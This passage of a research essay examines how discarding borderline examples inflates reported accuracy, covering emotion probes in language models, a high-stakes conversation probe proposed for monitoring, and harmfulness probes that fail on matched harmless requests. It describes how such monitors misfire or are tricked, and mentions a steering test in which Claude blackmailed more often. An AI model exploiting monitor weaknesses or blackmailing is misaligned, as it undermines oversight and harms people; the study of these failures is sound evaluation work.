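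In other tasks the labels might explain the whole drop. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 language models and three human coders answer yes-or-no questions about texts from 14 political science studies. For each text they set one coder aside and called the text clear if the other two agreed and ambiguous if they didn't. They then compared the models' answers with the third coder's. In the seven studies with more reliable coding, the models' average agreement with that coder was 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones.

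The highest possible accuracy also drops on the ambiguous texts, because when two coders disagree on a yes-or-no question, the third coder decides the label. If 66% of people would say yes, even an ideal classifier predicts that coder's vote only 66% of the time. The models may therefore have been about as good as possible on these texts. Consistent with this, most of them agreed with the human coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another.

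Nakamura and colleagues also found that some disagreement disappears when the question is clearer. For one study, they rewrote the instructions with better definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement between the coders, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models also ended up between 0.54 and 0.64, but two small, older ones got worse.

A similar problem probably affects ChaosNLI, whose instructions didn't tell annotators whether to assume that both sentences refer to the same people and events. According to *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025), close to half of the SNLI and MNLI items are ambiguous in this way. A confidence filter would discard many of these items as borderline, although clearer instructions might have resolved the ambiguity.

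ImageNetV2 is less vulnerable to the objection in one respect, because the researchers checked the images by hand. But an image can have more than one correct label. Workers judged whether a photograph contained a desk, for example, while the classifier had to choose one class out of 1,000 and might reasonably have named the laptop on top of it. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) counts two valid labels for 23.85% of ImageNetV2 images and more than two for another 24.03%. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the accuracy drop to such images. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that models do about as well on original ImageNet photographs of several objects as on those of one, if naming any of the objects counts as correct.

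I doubt this explains everything, though.

Recht and colleagues also counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's top five, so most confusions of this kind did not count as errors. The gap between TopImages and MatchedFrequency was still 10 points. In a parallel experiment with CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, people did about equally well on the old and new images that were hardest for models.

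### Spectrum bias in medicine

Medical studies can better answer the objection about labels, because doctors can often establish who has a disease without relying on a vote among annotators. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein drew attention to what researchers now call spectrum bias, which makes a test look better when a study compares very sick patients with very healthy people. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains how this inflates both sensitivity and specificity. Severe cases are easy to detect, which raises sensitivity, the share of sick people the test catches. Healthy volunteers rarely have anything that resembles the disease, which raises specificity, the share of healthy people it clears.

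The usual cause is a two-gate study, in which researchers recruit sick and healthy people from separate populations. This is much like taking dangerous requests from a crime forum and harmless ones from a cookery site. In *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, Hyde and colleagues note that methodologists advise against the design except in the earliest evaluation of a test. But Hyde and colleagues used it to study hearing screening for children starting school, because so few of the children had the condition.

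Lijmer and colleagues reviewed 184 diagnostic studies in 1999. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* reports that two-gate designs tended to overstate a test's diagnostic odds ratio threefold compared with studies that recruited everyone from one population. This ratio is the odds of a positive result in sick people divided by the odds in healthy people. Tripling it is less dramatic than it sounds. A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has an odds ratio of 16, and raising both rates to about 87% triples it to 48.

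For comparison, the filter in the toy model raised accuracy from 74.7% to 91.7%, which multiplied the odds ratio by about 14. Real two-gate studies seem to inflate the odds ratio less on average, perhaps because many include some moderate cases. But the review compared different studies, which may have differed in other ways.

An experiment with drug doses gives cleaner evidence because the experimenters knew exactly who had taken what, so disputed labels can't explain its results. Some police officers are specially trained to judge whether a person is under the influence of drugs, and *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* reviews the research behind this practice. In a laboratory study by Bigelow, officers examined people who had taken the same drug at different doses. The officers were less accurate at the lower dose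 for every drug tested this way. The accuracy figures highlighted in the study came from doses three and six times the usual prescription.

A later field study by Compton filtered cases at recruitment. It included only drivers whom other officers had already arrested as impaired and whose impairment was also apparent on a "cursory exam". High accuracy in that group is weak evidence of accuracy for drivers with subtler symptoms.

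Spectrum bias doesn't affect every test noticeably. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* (2026) pools studies of one such test. Several of the studies had recruited controls whom nobody suspected of having the disease. Excluding those studies gave a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99, not materially different from the main result. Only five studies remained, and the 95% interval for sensitivity ran from 0.59 to 0.92, so a moderate bias could have gone unnoticed. The high specificity is still informative. The test detects genetic material from the bacterium, which patients with other back problems don't have, however similar their symptoms. In this respect, patients without the disease are like the film reviews that formed two separate clusters, with almost nothing in between for a filter to remove.

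## What published probe studies kept and discarded

In one study of emotion in language models, the researchers trained and tested probes only on comments whose emotion the model had named correctly, which was about one comment in five. On those comments, the probes told pairs of emotions apart with more than 90% accuracy.

### Emotion probes and a model's correct answers

In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) asked whether language models arrange emotions as many psychologists do, along one scale from unpleasant to pleasant (valence) and another from calm to excited (arousal). They used GoEmotions, a dataset of 58,009 English Reddit comments. Three or five people labeled each comment, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral".

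Choi and Weber filtered the comments in three steps. First, they kept comments with a single label that several annotators agreed on, about 83% of the total. Next, they asked Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to choose one emotion for each comment from a shuffled list and, for each model, kept the comments it labeled as the annotators had. Gemma was correct about 19.4% of the time and Mistral about 13.7%. Finally, they dropped every emotion with fewer than 100 correctly classified comments, which left 20 emotions for Gemma and 16 for Mistral.

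For each pair of emotions, the researchers took equal numbers of comments for each emotion, trained a logistic-regression probe on 80% of them and tested it on the rest. Average accuracy across the pairs was above 90% at every layer for Gemma, and ranged from about 55% to 89% across layers for Mistral. Guessing would give 50%. The test comments had passed the same filters as the training comments.

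Choi and Weber used probe accuracy to draw a map of emotions, not to build an emotion detector. They treated the accuracy for each pair of emotions as the distance between them, so emotions the probe easily told apart counted as far apart. Inflated distances do little harm to a map if the inflation is similar for every pair, but it is misleading to quote the 90% as a probe's accuracy on emotional comments in general.

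The filter also makes it hard to compare the two models. Choi and Weber report that Gemma separates emotions much better than Mistral, but each model was tested on comments selected using its own confidence. Gemma's set had 2,212 neutral comments and 300 expressing love, while Mistral's had 103 neutral comments and 1,048 expressing love. The sets also covered different emotions. Some of the gap may well be real, since Gemma also classified more comments correctly, but a fair comparison would use the same comments for both.

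### The comments the models got wrong

The paper gives each model's own accuracy on the comments, but no probe accuracy that includes the comments the model got wrong. Choi and Weber saved the activations from those comments and studied them separately, so the paper still offers some useful evidence about them.

For each misclassified comment, Choi and Weber took the probe that separates the annotators' emotion label from the model's answer and measured how far the comment's activation lay from the probe's dividing plane. The misclassified comments lay much closer to the plane than the correctly classified test comments did. They were slightly nearer to the annotators' label in early layers and slightly nearer to the model's answer in late layers.

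The distance also predicted mistakes fairly well. A second classifier, trained on the distances at all layers, estimated whether the model's answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.813 for Gemma and 0.871 for Mistral. Its accuracy was 77.6% for Gemma, compared with 69.4% for always guessing that the model was wrong. For Mistral the figures were 85.7% and 82.2%, though the baseline would be nearer 74%, and the improvement larger, if calculated from the reported numbers of right and wrong answers. Results were similar for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a much bigger model, with an AUROC of 0.822.

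This is good evidence that the correctness filter removed comments from the region where a probe is least certain. The result comes from real activations and agrees with the toy model of film reviews, in which wrong answers cluster near the threshold. But the AUROC figures measure how well the distance predicts whether the model's answer was right, not how often a probe picks the annotators' emotion, so the probe accuracy is still missing.

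The missing accuracy on all comments could take a wide range of values. Suppose the average probe is right on 90% of the comments that Gemma classified correctly. If it is right on 80% of the others, its overall accuracy is about 82%. If it is right on 60% of them, its overall accuracy is about 66%. The closeness to the plane doesn't show which figure is more accurate, because Choi and Weber measured it only for the pair that the model had confused. If annotators chose "joy" and Gemma answered "excitement", the comment is probably difficult for the joy–excitement probe, but the joy–anger probe might still classify it easily.

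Many of the discarded comments are better described as hard than as borderline, because several annotators had agreed on a label that the model missed. The model may have interpreted others correctly. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (Iyer, Koyejo and Shani, 2026) describes one comment, "Btw–I love your flair!", that annotators had labeled "love". A small Llama model replied "Positive Emotional State" when asked for the emotion without a list to choose from. A correctness filter would discard this comment, although it is unambiguous and the model may have interpreted it correctly.

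Choi and Weber gave their models a list, which should prevent most such answers. But they compared only the first token of each reply with the list, so the filter still depended partly on whether a model followed the format.

### Emotion probes without the correctness filter

Iyer and colleagues studied the same collection of comments without removing the ones that the models misclassified. Of the 43,410 comments in the training portion, they kept the 36,308 (83.6%) with exactly one label. That share is close to Choi and Weber's 83%, so most of the difference between the two datasets comes from the correctness filter. The study covered seven models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters. Given the full list of labels, the six larger models named the right emotion for 20.6% to 26.5% of the comments.

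The probes had to choose among all 28 labels at once. Iyer and colleagues report macro F1, which combines, for each label, the share of its comments that the probe finds and the share of the probe's predictions of that label that are correct. The score is the average over labels, so a rare emotion counts as much as a common one, and 1.0 is perfect. The seven models scored between 0.360 and 0.404. The scores rose to 0.514–0.556 with seven broad emotion families instead of 28 labels, and to 0.623–0.654 with four sentiment classes.

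The filter can't be assumed to explain the gap between 0.38 and Choi and Weber's 90%, because the two tasks are too different. A 28-way probe has to score the right label above 27 others. If it did so 90% of the time for each of the 27, and those comparisons were independent, it would rank the right label first only about 6% of the time. The comparisons aren't independent, so a real probe would do much better than 6%, but the calculation shows that a 28-way score of 0.38 is compatible with accuracy above 90% on the average pair.

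Iyer and colleagues also read the activation at the last position of the prompt, while Choi and Weber averaged over all positions. In a check on one small model, averaging over the full prompt reduced the match between clusters and emotion labels from 0.171 to 0.042, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. It is therefore impossible to tell from comparing the two studies how much the correctness filter added.

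The broad arrangement of emotions that Choi and Weber found seems to hold up without their filter. Their map has positive emotions along one arm and negative emotions along another, with "neutral" near the point where the arms meet. It matched human ratings of valence and arousal significantly better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. Iyer and colleagues, who included the models' mistakes, also found that valence dominates. When they grouped the activations without using labels, the clearest grouping in every model had two clusters, which separated positive from negative comments with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two classes) between 78% and 84%.

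In all seven models, fear and nervousness were one of the three pairs of emotions that most often ended up in the same cluster. Embarrassment and remorse were among the top seven pairs, and grief and sadness among the top eleven. Choi and Weber's main analysis includes none of these pairs, because nervousness, embarrassment, remorse and grief all fell below its minimum of 100 correctly classified comments, for Mistral as well as Gemma. Gemma correctly classified only 37 nervous comments, 60 embarrassed ones and 58 remorseful ones, and the paper lists none for grief. The minimum was meant to give each probe enough data, but it also removed some of the emotions that are hardest to separate, so the average over the remaining pairs was probably higher than it would have been with them included.

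The same requirement affected the choice of models. Choi and Weber also tried Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B but left both out because neither had enough correct answers in more than three categories. Yet the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B had the second-highest 28-way probe score in Iyer and colleagues' study. Instruction tuning and a different prompt may account for the difference, but the excluded Qwen model's activations may also have contained plenty of information about emotion that did not show up in its answers.

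Even the less filtered study leaves out the comments most likely to be borderline, the roughly 7,100 with more than one label. Iyer and colleagues point out that these may be especially informative about the boundaries between emotions. GoEmotions had already removed emotions that were rare or difficult for annotators to distinguish. Each remaining comment has a single combined label, which doesn't show whether the annotators were unanimous or split.

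### Afraid against terrified, lonely against furious

Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, studied Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with descriptions of emotional situations from EmpatheticDialogues. They sampled 400 descriptions for each of ten emotions and kept even those that the model misunderstood. In some descriptions, the emotion is hard to identify. For example, in one labelled "anxious", a person drank all the coffee without sharing it and then felt "very strange".

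A probe choosing among the ten emotions was right 63.6% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. Bollepally and colleagues also trained a classifier on word frequencies alone, without the model, and it reached 54.6%. They then trained separate probes for all 45 pairs of emotions. These are some of the results:

| Pair | Probe on activations | Word frequencies only |
|---|---|---|
| Afraid and terrified | 60.3% | 61.4% |
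| Angry and furious | 60.9% | 57.2% |
| Devastated and sad | 75.5% | 66.7% |
| Sad and hopeful | 97.5% | 88.1% |
| Furious and grateful | 98.0% | 87.5% |
| Lonely and furious | 98.8% | 92.7% |

Every row used the same model and training method, so the choice of emotions alone changed accuracy by 38 points. For afraid and terrified, the probe did no better than counting words. A researcher who happened to compare only lonely and furious people could report near-perfect separation without any step that looks like filtering.

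The low scores may reflect overlap between the labels rather than a weakness in the model. "Terrified" mostly means very afraid, and one person might use it for an experience another would call frightening. If people reading the descriptions could recover the original label only 60% of the time, the probe would already be about as good as possible. Bollepally and colleagues don't report how well people do at this, so the result shows that the two labels are hard to separate but doesn't show why.

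These differences also affect how to read an average such as Choi and Weber's. Twenty emotions make 190 pairs. If a probe scored 95% on 170 of them and only 65% on the other 20, the average would still be about 92%. A reader needs the scores for pairs of close neighbors to find out whether a model distinguishes them.

Choi and Weber report no word-frequency baseline for their emotion probes, and probe accuracy on Gemma was already above 90% in the earliest layers, where a model has done little to combine words into meaning. A model that is right about one comment in five may be right mainly about comments with obvious words such as "thanks" or "love". If so, the filter would have made the task easier for a word-frequency classifier as well as for a probe. Nobody can check this from the published scores, but running such a classifier on the same filtered comments would take little compute.

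### Emotion vectors from generated stories

A researcher can avoid filtering by asking a language model to write clear examples. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hollowell's *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) describes their method in detail and repeats it on Gemma-2-27B, using new stories that Claude wrote to the same design.

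Claude wrote 12 stories for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, or 205,200 in total. The studied model read each story, and the researchers averaged its activations from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged over all 1,200 stories for an emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. This gave one direction per emotion, much like the mean-difference probe for film reviews. They also removed the directions along which emotionally neutral dialogues varied the most, to reduce the influence of things unrelated to emotion.

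Hollowell checked 300 of the new stories by hand and judged that 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion. None named the emotion. This is strong evidence that the stories match their labels, although only one person checked them. It also means that hardly any story is borderline. The set will rarely include a character who feels faintly uneasy, or whose mood a reader could take for either sadness or boredom.

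The later analysis averages each emotion's 1,200 stories into a single point, which removes most of the remaining variation. If the stories varied independently, the random error in that average would be about 35 times smaller than the spread of individual stories. Two emotions could therefore have clearly separate points even if many of their stories overlapped, and a map of the 171 points would not show the overlap.

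The main results concern how those points are arranged, and they replicated fairly well. The direction along which the points varied most correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.81 in the original study and 0.72 in Hollowell's. The next direction correlated with human ratings of arousal at 0.66 in the original and 0.67 in Hollowell's. Hollowell does not count the arousal result as replicated, because it appeared only with the full list of emotions and in later layers.

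The emotion categories had blurry boundaries even though the stories were clear. When Hollowell divided the emotions into ten families, about a third of the assignments changed with the algorithm's random starting point. The directions for "afraid" and "terrified" had a cosine similarity of 0.933, and those for "afraid" and "scared" 0.987, where 1 means identical. Writing prototypes leaves out faint and mixed cases of each emotion, but it doesn't make similar emotions distinct. This supports the method, because a procedure that created separation everywhere would have produced more stable families.

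Hollowell also measured the directions on ordinary text from a collection of 47,274 documents. On each emotion's direction, stories about that emotion scored higher on average than ordinary text, by 1.01 to 3.86 standard deviations of the ordinary text's scores, with a median of 2.08. The gap was largest for "playful" and below 1.2 for "troubled", "upset", "unhappy" and "hurt". If the scores for ordinary text follow a bell curve, more than a tenth of it scores higher than the average story about a troubled person.

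It would be wrong to count all of that text as false alarms, because some of it may really be about troubled people. Hollowell notes that generic distress is common in ordinary writing. The comparison also favors the stories, because the researchers derived the directions from them. A better test of borderline cases would use natural passages that people had rated for how strongly they express each emotion.

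Testing a probe on natural text can show that it works only on constructed examples. According to Hollowell, Sofroniew and colleagues built another probe to read a character's lasting emotional state. Its scores on natural documents were very low, and even the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content. They concluded that the probe had overfitted to peculiarities of its training examples.

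Directions found from clear examples can still be useful for changing a model's behavior. According to Choi and Weber's summary of the original study, adding the "desperate" direction to Claude's activations made it blackmail more often in tests, and adding the "calm" direction made it do so less often. Choi and Weber ran a similar experiment on Llama-3-70B-Instruct with their probe's direction between joy and anger. Three people rated the resulting sentences from 1 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). The average was 7.29 when the model was pushed toward joy and 1.08 toward anger, although the angry sentences were mostly incoherent and full of swearing. So the direction affects the tone of the model's output, which a meaningless artifact of the dataset probably wouldn't do. But the experiment doesn't establish that a comment's position along the direction measures its writer's mild irritation.

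### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues propose using their probe to monitor real traffic for high-stakes conversations, so the filter's effect on the score matters more in their study.

The probe's training data consisted of about 8,000 messages written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. GPT-4o first invented pairs of situations on similar themes, one with high stakes and one with low stakes. One pair matched a chemical plant illegally polluting the sea near a small town with a school composting project that was losing volunteers. GPT-4o then wrote messages that someone in each situation might send, varying the tone, length and language.

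GPT-4o also rated each message for stakes from 1 to 10 and gave its confidence in the rating on the same scale. McKenzie and colleagues labelled scores of 1 to 3 as low stakes and 8 to 10 as high stakes. They discarded messages that scored 4 to 7, along with those that had low confidence ratings. They applied this procedure to both the training data and six outside test datasets, which included medical notes, social media posts and conversations with chatbots.

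The paper gives two different confidence cutoffs for the test sets. The minimum is 8 in the main text and one part of the appendix, but 6 in the appendix section on how the researchers built these sets. The paper also doesn't state how many items the filter removed. The researchers began with roughly 1,000 to 4,000 items per dataset, but they also dropped items to get equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes cases, so readers can't work out from the final sizes what share the filter removed. The code and data are public and may resolve both points.

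Another of their filters made the task harder by removing messages dominated by words such as "minor" and "trivial", which had given away the label in early versions of the training data. This is good practice because it guards against a probe that only detects vocabulary, but a classifier based on word counts still reached 88.9% accuracy on the training data.

The probe's AUROC was above 0.99 on new messages from the same generator and averaged about 0.92 on the six outside datasets. Borderline cases can't explain this drop, because the researchers had removed them from both the generated and the outside data. The drop shows how much harder real text is than generated text, even when GPT-4o rated every example as clear. Restoring the examples with middle scores would very likely lower the outside average further.

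How much further the AUROC would fall depends on the share of items the filter discarded, which the paper doesn't report. Suppose stakes follow a bell curve, as positivity did in the toy model of film reviews, and the probe has an AUROC of 0.92 on the items the filter kept. If the filter removed the middle third of the data, the AUROC on the full dataset would be about 0.84. If it removed the middle two-thirds, it would be about 0.76. Real conversations may not follow a bell curve. If nearly all of them are plainly trivial or plainly serious, the filter removed little and 0.92 is about right. Reporting the share of discarded items would take one sentence and would largely distinguish these cases.

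The detection rate at a strict threshold is probably more fragile. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best language model McKenzie and colleagues tested as a monitor caught 55% of high-stakes conversations, compared with the probe's 43%. They conclude that neither their probes nor most of the language models could work as standalone monitors if false alarms directly affected users. Their main proposal is for the probe to score every conversation first and for a language model to then examine those with scores closest to the median, where the probe is least certain.

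In the tests, sending 40% of the conversations to a medium-sized monitor, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained for the task, gave the same performance as sending all of them. But that figure also comes from the filtered test sets. Ordinary traffic includes conversations with middle scores, so the probe would probably be uncertain more often, and a service might have to send well over 40% to the language model to get the same result. The filter may therefore have made the system look less dependent on the language model, as well as more accurate.

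### Did the filter remove what people find ambiguous?

McKenzie and colleagues are open about the difficulty. They describe the concept of high stakes as fuzzy, subjective and dependent on context, and they acknowledge that the probe may simply reproduce GPT-4o's interpretation of it. In their defense, they point to a check in which the paper's main contributors rated 20 items from each test set, with two reviewers for each item. The table shows how often the reviewers agreed with each other and with GPT-4o about whether the stakes were high:

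| Test set | Reviewers with each other | Reviewers with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Medical reports | 85% | 93% |
| Mental health posts | 85% | 92% |
| Anthropic's chatbot conversations | 80% | 89% |
| Conversations involving software tools | 79% | 87% |
| Doctor–patient dialogues | 78% | 84% |
| Aya red-teaming prompts | 58% | 75% |
| Overall | 78% | 87% |

The reviewers agreed with GPT-4o more often than with each other, which suggests that its labels are a reasonable summary of human judgment. Each set has only 20 items, so the figures in individual rows are imprecise. For example, the margin of error for the reviewers' agreement on the Aya set is about ±21 points.

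The reviewers apparently rated items that had survived the filter, since the items came from the finished test sets. If so, two people disagreed on more than a fifth of the conversations that GPT-4o had labelled clear, so a judge model's confidence is an imperfect guide to whether people find something ambiguous. This partly helps McKenzie and colleagues, because their test sets still contain a fair number of disputed items, and the AUROC of 0.92 includes them.

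The Aya set is the best test of that argument. It consists of short prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful replies, and many depend on cultural knowledge. One asks for a funny story about sati, the historical practice in which a widow burned to death on her husband's funeral pyre. The reviewers agreed with each other on only 58% of these prompts, not far above the 50% expected from coin flips, yet the probe's AUROC was about 0.90.

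That result is strong evidence that the probe can match GPT-4o on a difficult dataset, but weaker evidence that it recognizes high stakes as people understand them, because GPT-4o produced the labels used to calculate the 0.90. When people disagree this much, a probe can score well by learning how one judge resolves the disagreement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the assessment of this set is fuzzy and may vary between language models.

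Disagreement between people was also a poor predictor of where the probe struggled. Relative to the other methods, the probe did worst on the mental health posts, where the reviewers agreed 85% of the time. It raised false alarms on very short posts such as "What's the schedule?", and the researchers say they do not know why it did so badly overall. When they wrote messages to trick the probe, it classified a question about taking a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes until they deleted the word "emergency". Removing borderline cases does not prevent such errors, because most of these examples have clear answers.

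As a further defense, the paper reports that GPT-4o's stakes scores correlate with some dangerous behavior that other researchers had identified independently. The evidence is mixed. Higher scores correlated with more deception in two datasets, showed no clear relationship with it in two others, and correlated with less deception in a fifth.

They also argue that fuzzy concepts are unavoidable when monitoring real conversations. That's true, but it's at least as good a reason to test on the fuzzy cases as to leave them out. Their better argument for the filter is that a test needs reliable labels. A conversation with a stakes score of 5 doesn't clearly belong to either class, and forcing it into one would penalize the probe for an ambiguous label.

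### What a rerun could settle

A close reading of these papers shows what the researchers removed, whether they removed it from the test set, and what the published score covers. In Choi and Weber's case, it also shows that the removed comments lay close to the boundary. It can't show how much filtering inflated the scores. Comparing the papers doesn't help much, because Choi and Weber's study differs from Iyer and colleagues' in the prompt, the number of classes and how activations were read, as well as in the filter.

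To isolate the effect of the test filter, someone would have to retest a trained probe, without retraining it, on the unfiltered test data. This should be easy for Choi and Weber, who saved the activations of the misclassified comments. They could run the existing probes on those activations and count how often the result matched the annotators' label. If accuracy on all comments stayed near 90%, the worry about this study would largely disappear.

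GPT-4o already scored the conversations discarded from the high-stakes probe's dataset. A rerun could test whether the probe's score rises steadily with GPT-4o's 1-to-10 score, without having to assign a 5 to either class. This would still measure agreement with GPT-4o, so human ratings of the middle cases would be more informative. Training a new probe without the filter is a separate experiment, because changing the training and evaluation data at the same time would mix up their effects.

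The generated stories have no discarded examples to add back, so testing how those emotion directions respond to faint or mixed feelings would require new examples, either written for the purpose or collected from natural text.

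## Probes moved from clear contrasts to matched requests on one topic

Researchers usually train a probe for harmful requests on two collections that have very little in common. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), for example, trained a separate probe for each of 55 kinds of harm. Each probe's training data was ten harmful prompts and ten from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". Test accuracy was high, but the two groups come from different sources, so a probe could also separate them by topic or vocabulary.

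To find out what such a probe has learned, a researcher can freeze it and test it on matched pairs of requests. Both requests in a pair concern the same topic, but one is for help with something harmful and the other is for help with legitimate work. For example, one might be for help deploying malware without permission, and the other for help analyzing the same malware during an authorized investigation. Because the probe is frozen, any drop in its score must come from the new requests.

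### Five probes on matched requests

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, ran this test on five language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, Schwarz built a mean-difference probe from 100 requests in AdvBench, a collection of blatantly harmful requests, and 100 Alpaca instructions. Schwarz used another 100 of each to choose the layer and the threshold, setting the threshold so that about 95% of the harmful requests scored above it.

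The broad test used 320 new AdvBench requests and 250 prompts from *XSTest* (2023), a test of whether models are overcautious. These 250 prompts sound alarming but are harmless, for example a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. XSTest also has 200 unsafe prompts, made with minimal edits such as changing "a Python process" to "a person", but Schwarz didn't use them.

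For the matched test, language models drafted pairs of requests. Schwarz reviewed and labeled each pair by hand, and accepted it only if the two requests had the same topic and a similar form. This produced 450 pairs in four separate sets. The main analysis uses a set of 70 pairs, which Schwarz first reviewed without knowing which request was meant to be harmful.

| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, 70 pairs | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless partners flagged |
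|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 100% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 94% | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 94% | 69% |

The last two columns use the original threshold. At that threshold, the probes flagged at most 1.2% of the XSTest prompts, so they looked very safe to deploy. On the matched pairs, the Llama probe flagged all 70 harmful requests and 69 of the 70 harmless ones. The other three sets gave similar results. AUROC was 0.165 to 0.344 lower than on the broad test, and the probes flagged between 47% and 100% of the harmless requests.

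The high false-alarm rates are partly due to the type of probe. Schwarz also trained logistic-regression probes on the same 200 requests, and these made the opposite mistake. They flagged only 1% to 7% of the harmless partners but caught just 43% to 67% of the harmful requests, even though they caught 92% to 95% of new AdvBench requests. Their AUROC on the pairs was somewhat better, at 0.799 to 0.893. The 99% false-alarm rate is therefore not a property of harmfulness probes in general. For both types, a threshold chosen on the broad data worked badly on the pairs.

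### The right order without a usable threshold

The mean-difference probes still carried some information about which request in each pair was harmful. Schwarz measured this with pair ranking, the share of pairs in which the harmful request scores higher than its partner, with ties counting as half. Pair ranking was 83% for Llama, 89% for Mistral 7B and 93% for the other three models. AUROC is stricter here because it also compares requests from different pairs.

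A small example shows how the two measures can come apart. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, one for how dangerous the topic is and one for how harmful the requested action is. In the broad training data, every harmful request has the activation (1, 1) and every harmless one has (−1, −1). The difference between the means is (2, 2), so the probe gives topic and action equal weight. Dividing by two for simplicity, the score is topic plus action:

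| Request | Topic | Action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy a malicious program | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Analyze the program in an authorized investigation | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Post fake restaurant reviews | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Help a consumer group study fake reviews | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The harmful request scores higher in both pairs, so pair-ranking accuracy is 100%. But the harmless analysis of the malicious program scores 2 and the harmful request about restaurant reviews scores 1, so any threshold low enough to catch both harmful requests also flags the harmless analysis. AUROC is 0.75 because the harmful request scores higher in three of the four possible comparisons between a harmful and a harmless request.

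If the probe had been trained on these two pairs, the average topic value would have been the same in both classes. The difference between the means would have been (0, 2), so the probe would have separated the requests perfectly without using the topic. The activations are the same in both cases, so the probe's direction depends only on the choice of training examples.

Schwarz used balanced threshold error to check whether a new threshold would fix the problem. This is the average of the share of harmful requests missed and the share of harmless ones flagged. Schwarz chose the threshold on four-fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest, rotating the split so that every pair was tested once. A perfect probe would score 0, and guessing would score about 0.5.

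The mean-difference probes still misclassified 32 to 46 of the 140 requests, for error rates of 0.229 to 0.329. The logistic-regression probes did better, with error rates of 0.164 to 0.300, and four of the five were below 0.2. A badly placed threshold therefore explains much of the failure, particularly for logistic regression, but not all of it.

It is possible to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from whatever the two requests in a pair share. Suppose the scores in each class follow a bell curve. Let δ be the gap between the class means, T the variance that partners share and E the remaining variance. Then

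AUROC = Φ(δ / √(2(T + E))) and pair ranking = Φ(δ / √(2E))

T doesn't appear in the second formula because it cancels when a request is compared with its partner. Llama's figures of 0.701 and 0.829 imply that T makes up about 69% of the variance within each class, and the share for Qwen 2.5 32B is about 46%. These are rough estimates from 70 pairs, but they suggest that around half or more of the variation was unrelated to which request was harmful.

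Schwarz's shuffling test supports the same conclusion. For Llama, giving each harmful request a different partner from the same broad category lowered pair ranking from 83% to 71%. For Qwen 2.5 32B, pair ranking fell only from 93% to 88%, a drop that could just about be due to chance. But partners share similar phrasing as well as a topic, so neither calculation proves that the topic alone moved the scores.

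### What the activations contained

For three of the models, Schwarz trained new probes on the matched pairs and tested them on held-out pairs. AUROC was between 0.980 and 0.995, and balanced threshold error was between 0.036 and 0.114. Probes trained on the set of 70 pairs also reached an AUROC of 0.930 to 0.982 on the sets of 120 and 217 pairs. A linear probe could therefore detect the distinction from the activations, but the probes trained on the clear contrast had not learned it.

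The models could also tell the requests apart when asked. Schwarz showed Qwen 2.5 32B both requests from each of 151 pairs, once in each order, and asked which would be more harmful to fulfill. It chose correctly in both orders for 144 pairs.

The pairs also differ in wording, so these results need a caveat. Schwarz trained two text classifiers on the broad data without using activations, one counting words and the other counting short strings of characters. On the broad test they reached AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987, so vocabulary alone is nearly enough to classify those examples. On the 70 pairs their AUROCs fell to 0.535 and 0.567, close to chance and well below the probes. The probes had therefore learned something that the text classifiers hadn't.

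When Schwarz trained the text classifiers on matched pairs instead, their scores recovered to about 0.955. The pairs must contain consistent verbal cues, perhaps because a request for legitimate work is more likely to mention a review or an authorization. Adding the activation-based predictions to the text-based ones gave no measurable improvement, so the matched-pair probes may have relied on the same cues. If so, their scores of 0.98 or more would be weak evidence that the model represents the harmfulness of an action.

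The new probes also differed from the original ones in more than their training examples. They read the activation at the last token of the request, while the original probes took the highest value of each number in the activation across all tokens. They also used each model's standard chat formatting. Some of the improvement may come from these changes, although the original probes scored nearly perfectly on the broad test, so their way of reading activations was good enough for an easy contrast.

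### Other tests on unfamiliar requests

Schwarz's pairs are synthetic, and one person assigned all the labels, so it helps that other researchers have found similar losses with public datasets.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained probes on eight chat models. Their harmful requests came from AdvBench and a similar collection called HarmBench, and their harmless ones from Alpaca and another set of everyday instructions, Dolly. On new requests from the same sources, AUROC was at least 0.998. They then tested the probes for most of these models on harmful requests from two unfamiliar collections, against two kinds of harmless request:

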